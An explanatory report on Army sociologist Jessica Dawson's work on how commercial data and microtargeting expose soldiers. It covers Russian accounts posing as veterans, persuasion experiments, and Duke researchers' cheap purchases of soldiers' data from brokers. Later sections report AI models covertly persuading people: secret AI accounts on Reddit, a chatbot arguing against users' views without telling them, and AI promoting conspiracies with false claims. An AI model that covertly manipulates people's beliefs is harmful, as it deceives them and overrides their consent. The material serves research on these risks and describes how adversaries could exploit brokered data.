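# Jessica Dawson on commercial data, microtargeting and information warfare

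## Who is Jessica Dawson, and why does she call targeted advertising a security threat?

Jessica Dawson is a US Army lieutenant colonel and a sociologist at the Army Cyber Institute (ACI), which researches cyber and information issues at the US Military Academy, West Point. She studies the trade in personal data and what it lets hostile governments do to American soldiers and citizens. Her central paper, "Microtargeting as Information Warfare", appeared as a preprint in December 2020 and in 2021 in The Cyber Defense Review, a peer-reviewed journal from West Point's press. Microtargeting means using data about people to choose which individuals or small groups see a message, and often to tailor the message to them. Dawson argues that an industry that grew by using microtargeting to sell goods such as shoes also serves anyone who wants to find, study and influence Americans, so privacy is a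 matter of national security.

### From gun magazines to phone data

Dawson enlisted in 1995, rose to sergeant first class and became an officer in the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, in 2007, according to *#35 Dawson on Social Media Weaponization*, a podcast page from IPA, an association of information specialists. She holds a doctorate in sociology from Duke University. In the early 2020s she led the ACI's research team on information warfare. West Point's page *LTC Jessica Dawson, Ph.D* now lists her as an associate professor and chief of the ACI's Digital Force Protection Division. Force protection means keeping the military's people, families and facilities safe from hostile acts, and Dawson's division applies the idea to data.

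In her early article "Shall not be infringed", Dawson examined how the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights organisation, used religious language to change the meaning of the Second Amendment, the constitutional provision on the right to bear arms. An academic who had formed the same impression of religiosity at an NRA meeting wrote in Gun Culture 2.0's *The National Rifle Association's Sacralization of the Second Amendment* (2020) that Dawson had studied this more systematically.

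Dawson and her regular co-author, the sociologist Dana Beth Weinberg, then followed one kind of story through the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman* (Dawson and Weinberg 2020). The traditional story honours soldiers who sacrifice themselves for the nation. Contributors to the magazine changed it so that the heroes no longer had to be soldiers and the nation was distinct from its government. Dawson and Weinberg trace the change to "New War culture", a reaction to the trauma of Vietnam that gave a warrior's honour to armed men defending their families, if necessary against a state that might disarm them. They see the magazine as an example of a fringe idea moving into the mainstream. They studied the magazine's text, so their work doesn't establish what readers came to believe.

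Sociologists use the word "narrative" for a shared story like this, which explains events, assigns moral meaning and marks who belongs to a group. The narrative in *American Rifleman* is awkward for an army because it lets a person love the country while distrusting the government that gives soldiers their orders. Dawson has kept returning to it. *From Anti-Vaxxer Moms to Militia Men* (Weinberg and Dawson, 2021) examines narratives in Facebook groups that formed to oppose coronavirus lockdowns, and in her studies of Russian accounts she looks for the same appeals to patriotism.

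Dawson told CyberWire's *Microtargeting as information warfare* (2021) that she was drawn to data by Christopher Wylie's book about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy where he had worked. The paper on microtargeting followed. She later wrote an article for *Defense News* with Brandon Pugh, a lawyer at the R Street Institute, a think tank. R Street Institute's *Garmin's New Aviator Watch Partly Addresses a Risk the War in Ukraine* quotes their judgement that service members and veterans are now "high value targets in the information war". In 2023 Dawson wrote the introduction to *Hidden Stratagem*, a graphic novel from the ACI. Her colleagues Maggie Smith, Nick Starck and Joe Littell wrote the book's two commentaries. Dawson is not an author of the report that Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab (2023) produced for the ACI and the US Secret Service on how attackers might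 use microtargeting against prominent people and those close to them.

### How a soldier's data becomes a message

This example follows real steps but uses an invented sergeant named Hall, who lives in barracks in Texas and is behind on a car loan.

Hall installs a free map app on his phone that contains a tracker, code that reports a user's activity to another company. Ben Yelin, co-host of the CyberWire podcast, gives the example of X-Mode, whose code was in many apps. The company sold the location data it gathered, some of which reached US government agencies, and Apple and Google eventually banned X-Mode from their app stores. Websites carry trackers too, so when Hall applies online for help with college fees, the site may send his information to another company. Smith and Starck note in their commentary in *Hidden Stratagem* that the federal student-aid site once contained code, since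 removed, that sent users' information to Facebook.

From there the data spread to companies Hall has never heard of. Justin Sherman, then head of Duke University's research project on the data trade, explains in the afterword to *Hidden Stratagem* that an app may give advertisers a person's age, location and phone activity. Data brokers are companies that gather personal data from many sources and sell or license it. A broker can combine Hall's location history with his purchases and loan searches.

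The broker also infers things Hall has not disclosed. He has told no one his occupation, but his phone spends every night on an Army base, so the broker labels him "military". It adds "needs credit" because of his searches. Hall cannot see these labels or correct them if they are wrong. In 2013 the psychologist Michal Kosinski and colleagues reported that Facebook Likes alone could predict private traits, including religion, political views, sexual orientation and use of addictive substances. Defense One's *Why Data Privacy Is Crucial to Fighting Disinformation* (2020) cites this finding.

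The labels place Hall in an audience segment, a group that advertisers can pay to reach, such as soldiers in their twenties who want a loan. Dawson told CyberWire that buying access on Facebook took a business account and a credit card, and that the company did not vet the buyer. She described the targeting of soldiers as just another feature of the platform. A lender might use the segment to offer Hall refinancing, while a hostile intelligence service might use it to show him a story about generals growing rich as sergeants go into debt.

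A buyer can reach Hall through the platform without necessarily learning his name. An influence campaign can work with the segment alone, but a blackmailer needs identifying details, which a broker may sell. Sherman writes that some brokers' products are aggregated statistics, but many others link the attributes to names, phone numbers, emails and home addresses. A buyer with such a list can call Hall or wait outside his door.

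### The argument of "Microtargeting as Information Warfare"

Dawson's introduction to *Hidden Stratagem* has the same title as the paper and restates its argument, including the sentence about a marketing tool becoming a "disinformation machine." The Markup's *The National Security Risks of Microtargeting* (2022) quotes that sentence from the paper. The argument has the following steps.

1. Companies such as Facebook and Google give people free services and collect data about their lives in return. Dawson calls this the surveillance economy, and takes from the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff the related term "surveillance capitalism".
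2. The companies turn the data into predictions about individuals and aim advertising with growing accuracy.
3. The same tools can carry political falsehoods, and foreign governments can use them.
4. Little in American law prevents it. Intelligence agencies, banks and hospitals handle data under rules, while the platforms operate in what she calls "ungoverned spaces".
5. Foreign agents have always gone after key individuals, and the advertising system gives them a new way to reach those in uniform.

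She concludes that "domestic digital privacy is a national security issue" and that the Department of Defense should do more to defend service members' privacy.

Few people dispute the business model described in the first two premises, though the accuracy of the predictions is more open to dispute. For the fourth premise, Dawson relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post but has little to do with collecting data. The premise is better supported by the gaps in privacy law that let brokers sell sensitive information legally, which Sherman emphasizes.

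Most of the difficulty is in the third premise. Dawson grants that hardly anyone would be troubled by an advertisement for nappies shown to a parent who needs them, but she worries that advertisers now sell ideology the same way. The nappy advertisement works by finding someone who already wants the product, and it does not follow that the method can give people a want or a loyalty they did not have. Dawson goes further in an essay for *Invisible Force*, an earlier graphic novel from the ACI and Arizona State University. In a passage quoted by Stars and Stripes (2022), she says that political microtargeting and military information operations use the same methods and differ only in who is targeting whom, which she calls "a distinction without difference". This is a fair description of the technique, but she overlooks the fact that a candidate usually wants voters to know who is asking for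 their support, whereas a foreign service has every reason to hide.

Others in national security were saying similar things when the preprint came out. Joseph Brendler, a retired Army major general who had worked with US Cyber Command, told a conference that month that commercial technology for influencing people had become "an unregulated arms market", as Defense One reported.

Dawson makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that targeted messages can change what people believe and do. If they seldom do, this danger is smaller, however much data an adversary holds. The second is that data anyone can buy leaves individuals open to blackmail, recruitment or physical harm. That danger exists even if advertisements change no one's mind. For example, a foreign officer who learns that a sergeant is in debt can offer him money, as officers could before the internet.

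The exposure claim depends on fewer steps of reasoning, and other writers support it. Sherman lists gambling addicts, people with depression and people with poor credit among the groups whose details brokers sell, and a foreign actor could use any of these conditions to put pressure on someone. A writer in American Affairs observes that a foreign intelligence service has little need to steal data it can buy cheaply on the open market. Sherman thinks foreign actors are more likely to break into a broker's systems and take data the broker has already collected and sorted. If he is right, banning sales to foreigners would leave much of the danger in place, because brokers would still hold the data. In October 2025 a Senate Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing on the threat that commercially available data poses to defence personnel, and Sherman gave evidence (Sherman 2025, *Protecting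 U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance*).

### Documented cases and imagined ones

"This is not a hypothetical issue," Dawson writes, and she follows the sentence with a real case and then several imagined ones.

The real case is that of a US Army reservist whom conspiracy theorists falsely named as "patient zero" of the COVID-19 pandemic, and who then faced a torrent of online attacks. Dawson writes that China accused her, but according to the headline of the CBS News report in Dawson's notes, trolls spread the story and China then amplified it. In both accounts, a foreign state contributed to the harm the soldier suffered. Yet Dawson gives no sign that anyone bought data about the reservist or aimed paid messages at a chosen audience. The case shows that one soldier can become the subject of a hostile story, but it is little evidence of a threat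 from the advertising system.

Cambridge Analytica bears more directly on her subject. The firm collected the data of 87 million Facebook users without permission, according to International Policy Digest's *Targeted Advertising*. Dawson also cites a Channel 4 News investigation into the use of the firm's data to discourage opposing voters from turning out in 2016. This is good evidence that a campaign tried to use personal data against particular voters, but it doesn't show whether those voters stayed home as a result. Her remaining political example, a case study about a campaign to defeat a ballot measure, comes from Facebook, which was selling the advertisements.

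She mentions another real event, the 2020 murder of a soldier at Fort Hood and the outrage that followed on social media, as proof that a local incident can have national impact. She is right that it can, but she does not show what part microtargeting played.

The cases closest to Dawson's military conclusion are hypothetical. In one, a defence contractor targets a senior officer to sway a purchasing decision. In another, North Koreans identify the operator of a missile system and blackmail him. In a third, China persuades key American officers that it poses no threat in the Pacific, and the United States moves its forces accordingly. Blackmailing the missile operator, an example of exposure, would require only his name and a secret. Persuading the officers would require much more. The messages would have to outweigh years of training, intelligence briefings and colleagues who disagree, and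 the officers would then have to get the policy adopted.

*Hidden Stratagem* is a story about possibilities like these. Brian David Johnson wrote it, with Dawson as special adviser, from research in "threatcasting", a method of imagining future threats to prepare for them. In 2030 an agent explains to an executive of Periodic, a giant data company, how the agent's side used Periodic's data to wreck a mining agreement between a rival firm and the fictional country of Atropia. The operation reached a politician through his children's environmental beliefs and found a lonely security guard on a dating app. An engineer with irreplaceable knowledge left for a better salary after his feed filled with pictures of the riding school his daughter longed to attend. An intelligence agent whose grandfather died at Chernobyl leaked documents about a nuclear submarine, and an officer searching for that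 submarine put less effort into the search after repeatedly being shown news about other people's profits.

The book is good at showing how small a push might be and how innocent each one would look. But its own disclaimer states that it is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such pushes work. Every push in it succeeds because the writer needs it to. If a real plan depended on five people, and each independently had a 50% chance of responding as intended, it would succeed about 3% of the time.

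### Her view in interviews

Dawson told The Markup that her opinions do not represent the Army or the Department of Defense. In the same interview, she defined information warfare as controlling and manipulating information, including advertising and propaganda, to bring populations around to one's own perspective. She said her team wanted "to learn how to defend the American soldier against information manipulation," not to get better at conducting information warfare.

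Dawson told CyberWire how she fears false beliefs could harm a unit. A soldier who believes false claims about masks could catch the virus, sending the whole squad into quarantine and stopping its training. Soldiers who think the president is illegitimate have a reason to doubt orders from their commander in chief. She added that Americans had questioned presidents' legitimacy since the disputed election of 2000, and that social media had amplified the habit but hadn't started it. Her accounts of how a belief could weaken a unit are plausible, but she gave no measure of how often this has happened.

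Her larger concern, as a sociologist, is social cohesion. She told The Markup that personalised feeds divide a society into "atomized individuals" who no longer see one another as members of a community with shared interests, and that a democracy needs people who can disagree and still do hard things together. This loss could occur even if no single message changed anyone's mind, which would make it hard to trace to any one advertiser.

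Dawson's idea of microtargeting also includes the way platforms automatically rank posts. When she switched to an application that showed Twitter posts in order of time, she found it a "radically different experience", with people reappearing whom the algorithm had stopped showing her. Twitter's own ranking had hidden them, without anyone paying for it. Dawson favours a law against behavioural advertising, but that would not by itself change how a platform ranks ordinary posts. She tends to treat paid targeting and automatic ranking as parts of one system, which they are commercially, but an adversary exploits them differently. He can buy targeted advertising, but he has to provoke reactions for the ranking to spread his posts.

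Dawson makes stronger claims about persuasion in interviews than in print, but she also expresses more doubt. "We're all persuadable on something," she told The Markup, especially around a birth, a death or a divorce. This claim is so broad that it is almost impossible to refute, because any message that fails can count as the wrong message for that person. But a year earlier, she had told CyberWire that there were "really big questions" about whether Cambridge Analytica's methods worked as manipulation at all, and that "we don't actually know what this stuff does."

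## What did her studies of Russian accounts find, and do such messages change minds?

Dawson's evidence about an actual foreign campaign comes mainly from two papers she wrote with Weinberg about social media accounts that Russians ran under false American identities. Many belonged to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company. Twitter identified the accounts and published their posts in an archive, so the papers are a good guide to what the operators wrote. Other researchers have tested whether such messages change minds and, outside the laboratory, have mostly found small effects or none.

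### How a story about vaccines can lead to one about militias

In their 2021 paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Weinberg and Dawson tried to explain why mothers worried about vaccine safety joined armed militia members at the lockdown protests of spring 2020, although the two groups seemed to want different things. They argue that both groups already believed a story in which the government and a corrupt elite betray ordinary people.

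A short phrase can bring such a story to mind for anyone who knows it. "Big Pharma" suggests drug companies hiding the harm they do, and "homeless vets" suggests a government that abandons its soldiers. Weinberg and Dawson sort dozens of these phrases into families, such as wellness, gun rights and the betrayed military, and link families that share phrases or the theme of betrayal. Someone drawn in by one family can easily move on to a linked one. Platforms speed this up by recommending content with similar keywords, regardless of what each group means by them. When the researcher Nina Jankowicz joined two Facebook groups of this kind, Facebook suggested in less than 12 hours a page whose owner hinted that the Democratic Party had organised the George Floyd protests.

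Weinberg and Dawson call their network "theoretical". They based it on their own research into common stories and did not measure how often people moved along its links. A researcher could test it by recording the order in which people join groups and checking whether they move to neighbouring stories more often than to distant ones.

To show the power of recommendations, they rely on the figure that 64% of people who join extremist Facebook groups do so because an algorithm suggested it. The original finding counted joins, not people. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal report, quote a 2016 presentation by a Facebook researcher: "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools." If one enthusiast joins 16 groups through recommendations, and nine other people each join one group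 they found themselves, recommendations account for 64% of the joins but only 10% of the people. The difference could matter because the same presentation described a small set of hyperactive users with outsized influence in these groups.

The presentation also concerned large political groups in Germany, though other employees said the problem was wider. Weinberg and Dawson, who cite a later magazine article for the figure, mistakenly count joins as people, as does a news summary reproduced by the Social Science Research Council. Facebook disputed the Journal's overall account. Its vice-president for integrity, Rosen (2020), wrote in *Investments to Fight Polarization* that the reporters had ignored dozens of changes informed by the company's research. The figure is still good evidence that Facebook's recommendations helped extremist groups grow, but it doesn't measure how many people joined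 them.

### The WARP framework

Weinberg and Dawson also offer a framework for how stories draw people into a cause. They call it WARP, after its four parts.

| Part | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponize | What a messenger uses a story to do | Attract an audience, frighten it, tie its interests to those of a larger group |
| Activate | How an individual responds | Like a post, share it, argue for it, turn up at a protest |
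| Radicalize | How a group builds a shared identity | Thank supporters, define who belongs, warn of an enemy, urge violence |
| Persuade | The rhetorical devices in the message | Stack related stories, repeat a phrase, cite a trusted source, invoke God |

One of their examples is a Russian tweet telling Americans that "you can love your country without having to love your... government", with the hashtag #BeingPatriotic. Weinberg and Dawson place it under Radicalize because it redefines patriots as people who love the nation and not the state. The tweet also fits the rest of the framework. The hashtag attracts people who think of themselves as patriots, which is a use of Weaponize, and the appeal to love of country is the kind of device listed under Persuade. Anyone who shared the tweet was Activated, but the archive does not show how particular readers responded or what they did next. Dawson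 and Weinberg had already found the same separation of nation from government in *American Rifleman*, so the idea was not Russian in origin.

They chose the tweets to illustrate the framework, so the examples can't test it. The framework's four parts contain 30 labelled moves, and almost any political message will match at least one. For example, an American senator who honours fallen soldiers on Memorial Day is doing what the framework calls "resonate". WARP helps a reader notice how a message works, but it does not distinguish a hostile campaign from an ordinary one.

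Weinberg and Dawson partly accept this. They write that foreign and domestic campaigns use the same stories, so their separate effects probably can't be disentangled, and that it is unclear whether the Russians polarised anyone or found people who were already polarised. Yet in their conclusion they describe Russian messages as seeds that "bloomed" into the alliance against lockdowns. The archive gives that claim little support, because the Russian accounts' English tweets peaked around the 2016 election and few of them discussed the pandemic.

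### Soldiers and veterans in the Russian archive

The later paper, *How the Russian Influence Operation on Twitter Weaponized Military Narratives* (Weinberg, Dawson and Edwards, 2023), has a firmer basis because it is quantitative. It started from an investigation that Vietnam Veterans of America published in 2019. According to the paper, the organisation found Russian-backed accounts impersonating veterans and veterans' groups on social media. One Facebook page, "Veterans of Vietnam", used the organisation's logo and won trust by sharing information about the war and veterans' benefits. The fake accounts also spread slogans such as "vets before illegals". By this account, the ultimate aims included espionage and cheating people out of money.

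Weinberg, Dawson and April Edwards, of the US Naval Academy, asked whether the same thing had happened on Twitter. They took 1,408,712 English tweets posted between 2009 and February 2021 from 2,370 accounts that Twitter had tied to the IRA or to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. To find tweets about the military, they built a list of 571 terms, some suggested by members of the military community on Twitter. The terms ranged from "veterans" to insider slang such as "gunny". They dropped abbreviations such as "Col", which turn up inside unrelated words, and screened out phrases such as "New England Patriots", the football team.

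Military terms appeared in 12.14% of the tweets, and the 148 accounts with military terms in their profiles posted 12.7% of all tweets. Tweets in either group made up 22.6% of the archive, or about 319,000 tweets, which implies that about 31,000 tweets (2.2%) were in both.

The military-style accounts were 6.2% of the accounts but posted 12.7% of the tweets, which works out to about 1,200 tweets each, against about 550 for the others. A few very busy accounts could produce that gap. By the same figures, only about 18% of the tweets from military-style accounts contained a military term, compared with about 11% of the tweets from the rest, so the supposed soldiers and veterans were mostly posting about other subjects. This is what one would expect if the operators wanted a veteran's authority for messages on those subjects.

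The operators showed little knowledge of military life. "Military", "army" and "veterans" were among the most common terms, but references to particular units or deployments did not appear. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that the Russians imitated military people without an insider's understanding. If so, the accounts may have been more convincing to civilians who admire soldiers than to soldiers, who would be more likely to notice the impersonation.

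### From sacrifice to betrayal

To see what stories the accounts told, the researchers took the 5,000 most retweeted tweets with military content and the 5,000 most retweeted from military profiles. They closely read the tweets that mentioned veterans and found that two stories stood out.

The Russian accounts attracted an audience with stories of sacrifice. One tweet celebrated a Marine who had lost a leg in Afghanistan and ran the Boston Marathon carrying an American flag. Another told of a serviceman who found a way to bring home a stray dog he had met there. The accounts presented liking and sharing such posts as a way to support the troops. Each share also put the account in front of more people and made it look more trustworthy.

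Stories of betrayal gave that audience someone to blame. Some tweets raised real grievances about homeless veterans or poor military healthcare. Others contrasted deserving veterans with refugees and illegal immigrants, who were supposedly getting the help that veterans had been denied. A few were much more extreme: "The government that doesn't respect its veterans should be overthrown!"

Most of the tweets leaned right, but the most shared one with military content leaned left. Its writer defended kneeling during the national anthem and attacked Donald Trump for calling a senator "Pocahontas" in front of Native American war heroes. People shared it more than 50,000 times and liked it more than 150,000 times. It was probably so popular because plenty of Americans could have written the same thing.

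Weinberg and colleagues describe a strategy in which sacrifice stories build trust and betrayal stories then exploit it. This is plausible, and the slogans fit it. But the researchers sorted tweets by theme and did not follow an account's audience over time, so they have not shown that people drawn in by the Marine went on to read about overthrowing the government. They also acknowledge that a high retweet count may mean that a message moved people or that Russian agents were promoting it.

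A larger weakness is that the study doesn't compare the Russian tweets with ordinary American ones. Americans who argue about politics also mention veterans and the army. If 10% of their tweets contained a term from the list, the Russian figure of 12.14% would be unremarkable. If only 3% did, the Russians were using military themes about four times as often as the people they imitated. Running the same list on a sample of American political tweets from the same months would show whether the Russian figure was unusual.

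The study is strong evidence that Russian operators impersonated American soldiers and veterans to attack trust in the government, but weak evidence for Dawson's argument about the trade in personal data. Anyone can open an account, write "veteran" in the profile and add a patriotic hashtag without buying any information about the readers. The IRA also bought advertisements on Facebook, but the Twitter archive shows what the accounts posted, not how the operators chose their audience. Weinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not measure the campaign's effect on individuals.

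### Did the Russian accounts change minds?

The research was mixed when Weinberg and Dawson wrote for Brookings. They cite one group of researchers who found that Twitter users who regularly engaged with IRA accounts changed their behaviour more over time, and another who found no effect. The first finding is hard to interpret, because people who seek out angry political accounts may already be changing.

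The most informative study of the 2016 campaign came later, in *Nature Communications* in 2023. Gregory Eady and colleagues compared American Twitter users' survey answers with the Russian posts that had appeared in their feeds. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and later changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their study covers one platform in one election, before operators had AI to write for them, and cannot exclude a small effect. But if the Russian tweets had changed many minds, some sign of it should have appeared in the data.

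### Does tailoring a message make it more persuasive?

Dawson's argument depends on messages working better when the sender knows something about the reader. Weinberg and Dawson cite research by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that advertisements matched to people's personalities got more clicks and purchases. This is real evidence that tailoring works, but it covers only product advertising.

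The evidence on politics is less favourable. In 2020, Alexander Coppock and colleagues reported on 59 experiments with political advertisements and found small effects regardless of who sent or received the message. This weakens the case for microtargeting, which is most useful when some people respond far more strongly than others. In experiments published in 2025, messages that AI customised to the individual were not much more persuasive than a single generic message, although AI makes it cheap to write a different one for every reader.

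Tailoring did better in a test on Reddit. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts for about four months in a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users give to comments that changed or seriously challenged their view. Personalised comments did best, though only narrowly better than generic ones. Because the forum's users had invited disagreement, they were an unusually willing audience. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash over the lack of consent. If the results hold, they support Dawson's worry about personal information, but the AI worked from users' public posts and needed no data from a broker.

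### What AI adds

Conversation with an AI persuades much better than an advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Votes can also be changed, though less easily than opinions on policy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes a chat of about six minutes that shifted Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

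In the most demanding test, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) compared AI with human experts in four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in text and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

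The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Human persuaders who relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. This is a problem for Dawson and Weinberg's emphasis on narrative, although a 14-minute conversation is a poor test of a story that someone has heard for decades.

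Dawson is particularly concerned about false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. An army that noticed a false story spreading would therefore have some chance of undoing the damage.

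Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting shift of nearly two points from one conversation is still considerable, if an operator can get people to have the conversation. The participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers doubt that such long exchanges are easy to arrange elsewhere.

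Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate.

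Their result is more reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into other conversations than about fake veterans. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, so it may have had few chances to make its case. A Russian operator posing as a former Marine hides who he is but can argue openly. His difficulty is getting a stranger to listen for long enough. This difficulty may help explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found impressive results in studies but no evidence of AI persuasion outside them. A well-hidden campaign would leave little evidence, though it would be hard to miss if it changed millions of minds.

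### Could a small average hide serious harm?

Dawson has a reasonable reply to most of these findings. An army has to worry about more than its average soldier, because one person who leaks secrets or attacks colleagues can do great damage. Weinberg and Dawson say in their Brookings paper that some people are more susceptible to such messages than others.

The experiments could easily miss those people. If a campaign affects only one person in 10,000, a study of 3,160 people would probably include nobody it affected, and the average effect would be indistinguishable from zero. Among the roughly 1.3 million Americans on active duty, the same campaign would affect about 130.

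Weak average effects therefore do not rule out the harm Dawson fears most, but they do count against her broader claim that targeted messages can persuade whole populations to adopt an adversary's view. Evidence of that harm is still needed, because neither paper on the Russian accounts identifies anyone whom the messages moved to act. Someone investigating a leak or an attack could look for such evidence by tracing what the person responsible had read and who had contacted them beforehand.

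An adversary who wanted to reach only those 130 people would still have to find them. Purchased data might help, but a fake veterans' page can help find them without it, because the people most drawn to its story may identify themselves by replying.

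## What can an outsider learn about soldiers from commercial data?

An outsider can buy a soldier's name, home address and email for about 20 cents, sometimes with details of the soldier's health, debts and children. Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) bought such data for *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, a year-long study at Duke University funded by the ACI. Dawson did not co-write the study, but it is direct evidence for her claim that commercial data exposes soldiers. Evidence that an adversary had used such data against American troops in a war came only in 2026, and it is less specific than some accounts suggest.

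### What the Duke researchers bought

The researchers contacted 12 American data brokers from a new .org address and bought five datasets from three of them. They then returned to the same three brokers with a .asia address and an internet connection that appeared to be in Singapore, and bought three more datasets.

| Buyer's address | Seller | People listed | Price per record | Contents besides contact details |
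|---|---|---|---|---|
| .org | Broker 3 | 5,000 on active duty | $0.20 | Branch of service |
| .org | Broker 3 | 5,000 friends and relatives of military personnel | $0.20 | None |
| .org | Broker 3 | 15,000 military personnel | About $0.22 | 15 health conditions |
| .org | Broker 4 | 5,000 on active duty | $0.125 | None |
| .org | Broker 6 | 4,951 on active duty around Washington, DC | $0.213 | Politics, religion, net worth, credit rating |
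| .asia | Broker 3 | 5,000 serving members and veterans | $0.32 | None |
| .asia | Broker 4 | 5,000 serving members and veterans | $0.12 | Marital status, home value, interest in gambling |
| .asia | Broker 6 | 5,048 serving members and veterans, some near named bases | $0.25 | Religion, credit rating, children's ages and sexes |

At these prices, 10,000 records would cost between $1,200 and $3,200. The researchers spent roughly $10,400 on about 50,000 records. Larger orders cost less per person. Broker 6 listed what seem to be basic contact details for as little as one cent per person on an order of 1.5 million people, or $15,000 in all. A small criminal gang or any government could afford that.

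The three sellers made few checks on the buyers. Broker 4 asked to verify their identity by phone, but let them skip the call if they paid by wire transfer. When the buyers returned with the .asia address, Broker 4's salesperson wrote that the firm was "having a hard time internally" because it could not vet them. Broker 4 withheld income and credit data but still sold them the list that recorded an interest in gambling. Broker 6 never asked the .asia buyers who they were or why they wanted the data.

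Other brokers were more cautious. Two objected that the buyers had no website or were not a verified company, and a location broker said it did not sell data around military bases. Three brokers sold data, but the other nine did not all refuse. The researchers dropped four of them whose data seemed similar to what others offered.

The researchers also had less to hide than a foreign spy would. They truthfully told brokers that they were doing market research, their .asia website named Duke, and they gave the university's address for billing. A broker who checked could have decided that the sale was harmless, although the researchers had no evidence that any broker visited the site. An intelligence officer would need better cover, but a front company with an American address might be enough.

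### Labels for military customers

In December 2023 Dawson and three ACI colleagues followed the Duke study with their own report, *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Fox, Master and colleagues, 2023). It examined a catalogue of 650,000 audience segments from 93 sellers on Xandr, Microsoft's advertising platform. The news site The Markup had published the catalogue that June.

Some segments covered customers of USAA, a financial company that serves military families. One was labelled "Has Financial Accounts With USAA", and others covered heavy users of its website, visitors to its branches and people likely to respond to its emails. The catalogue also had segments for customers of Navy Federal Credit Union and Pentagon Federal. Fox and colleagues point out that a swindler who knows where a soldier banks can send a more convincing warning about a problem with the account.

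They also write that anyone could cheaply acquire "lists of individuals" with large debts, or of gun owners who had recently divorced and were drinking too much. An advertiser can normally reach a segment without seeing its members' names, so the catalogue alone doesn't establish this claim. However, the lists the Duke researchers bought did include names.

Military discounts identify people with military ties more reliably than data brokers do. Many online shops give the discount only to customers who prove their military service through ID.me, a company that verifies identities. According to Fox and colleagues, a shop that uses ID.me gains a confirmed list of people with military ties, whereas a broker usually has to guess. They warn that someone could use this information for fraud or influence, but they do not trace any fraud to it.

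The military's own retailer, the Army and Air Force Exchange Service, had a similar problem. It sells goods to service members and their families, so a company that sees someone shopping on the exchange's website has strong evidence of that person's connection to the military. Fox and colleagues scanned the site with a tool called Blacklight and found 22 advertising trackers, 14 cookies from other companies and software that records what visitors type. Managers at the exchange said there were so many trackers because they were switching analytics providers. They added a check on outside code and promised a legal review of their privacy policies and a new site that would fix most of the problems. The exchange apparently did not plan to expose its customers, which suggests that ordinary commercial habits can do so unintentionally.

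### How ordinary details add up

A broker could guess that the invented Sergeant Hall was a soldier because his phone was on a base every night. A broker could also reach that conclusion by combining enough weaker clues.

Two habits that are not secret can together show that someone is probably a soldier. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 adults in a county are soldiers, and that 60% of the soldiers and 5% of everyone else use a certain bank. The bank's local customers then include 3,000 soldiers and 4,750 other people, so a customer is probably not a soldier. Suppose also that 80% of the soldiers and 4% of the others buy boots from a certain shop. If the two habits are otherwise unrelated, 2,400 soldiers and 190 other people do both. A broker who labelled all of them "military" would be right about 93% of the time.

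Real habits are seldom so independent. Veterans, spouses and civilian employees might use the same bank and shop as soldiers, so the broker would label many of them as soldiers too. An advertiser might not mind these errors, and neither would an adversary who wanted to reach the whole military community.

Location data makes such combinations more powerful. Broker 8 told the Duke researchers that it identified phones by a supposedly anonymous number, but it also offered to take a customer's list of people and add habits inferred from their movements. Sherman and colleagues reason that the company must be able to match phones to names. They did not buy the service, so they could not test how well it worked.

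### Could a buyer find a future traitor?

Jaclyn Fox, the first author of *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, took the idea further in a paper she wrote alone, *The New Insider Threat* (Fox, 2024). She asked whether an outsider could use commercial data to find people with access to secrets who might turn against their employer. She drew on earlier research to identify the temperaments, personal troubles and motives that recur in such cases. She then searched the Xandr catalogue for labels that could stand in for them, and concluded that an outsider could compile a list of vulnerable insiders.

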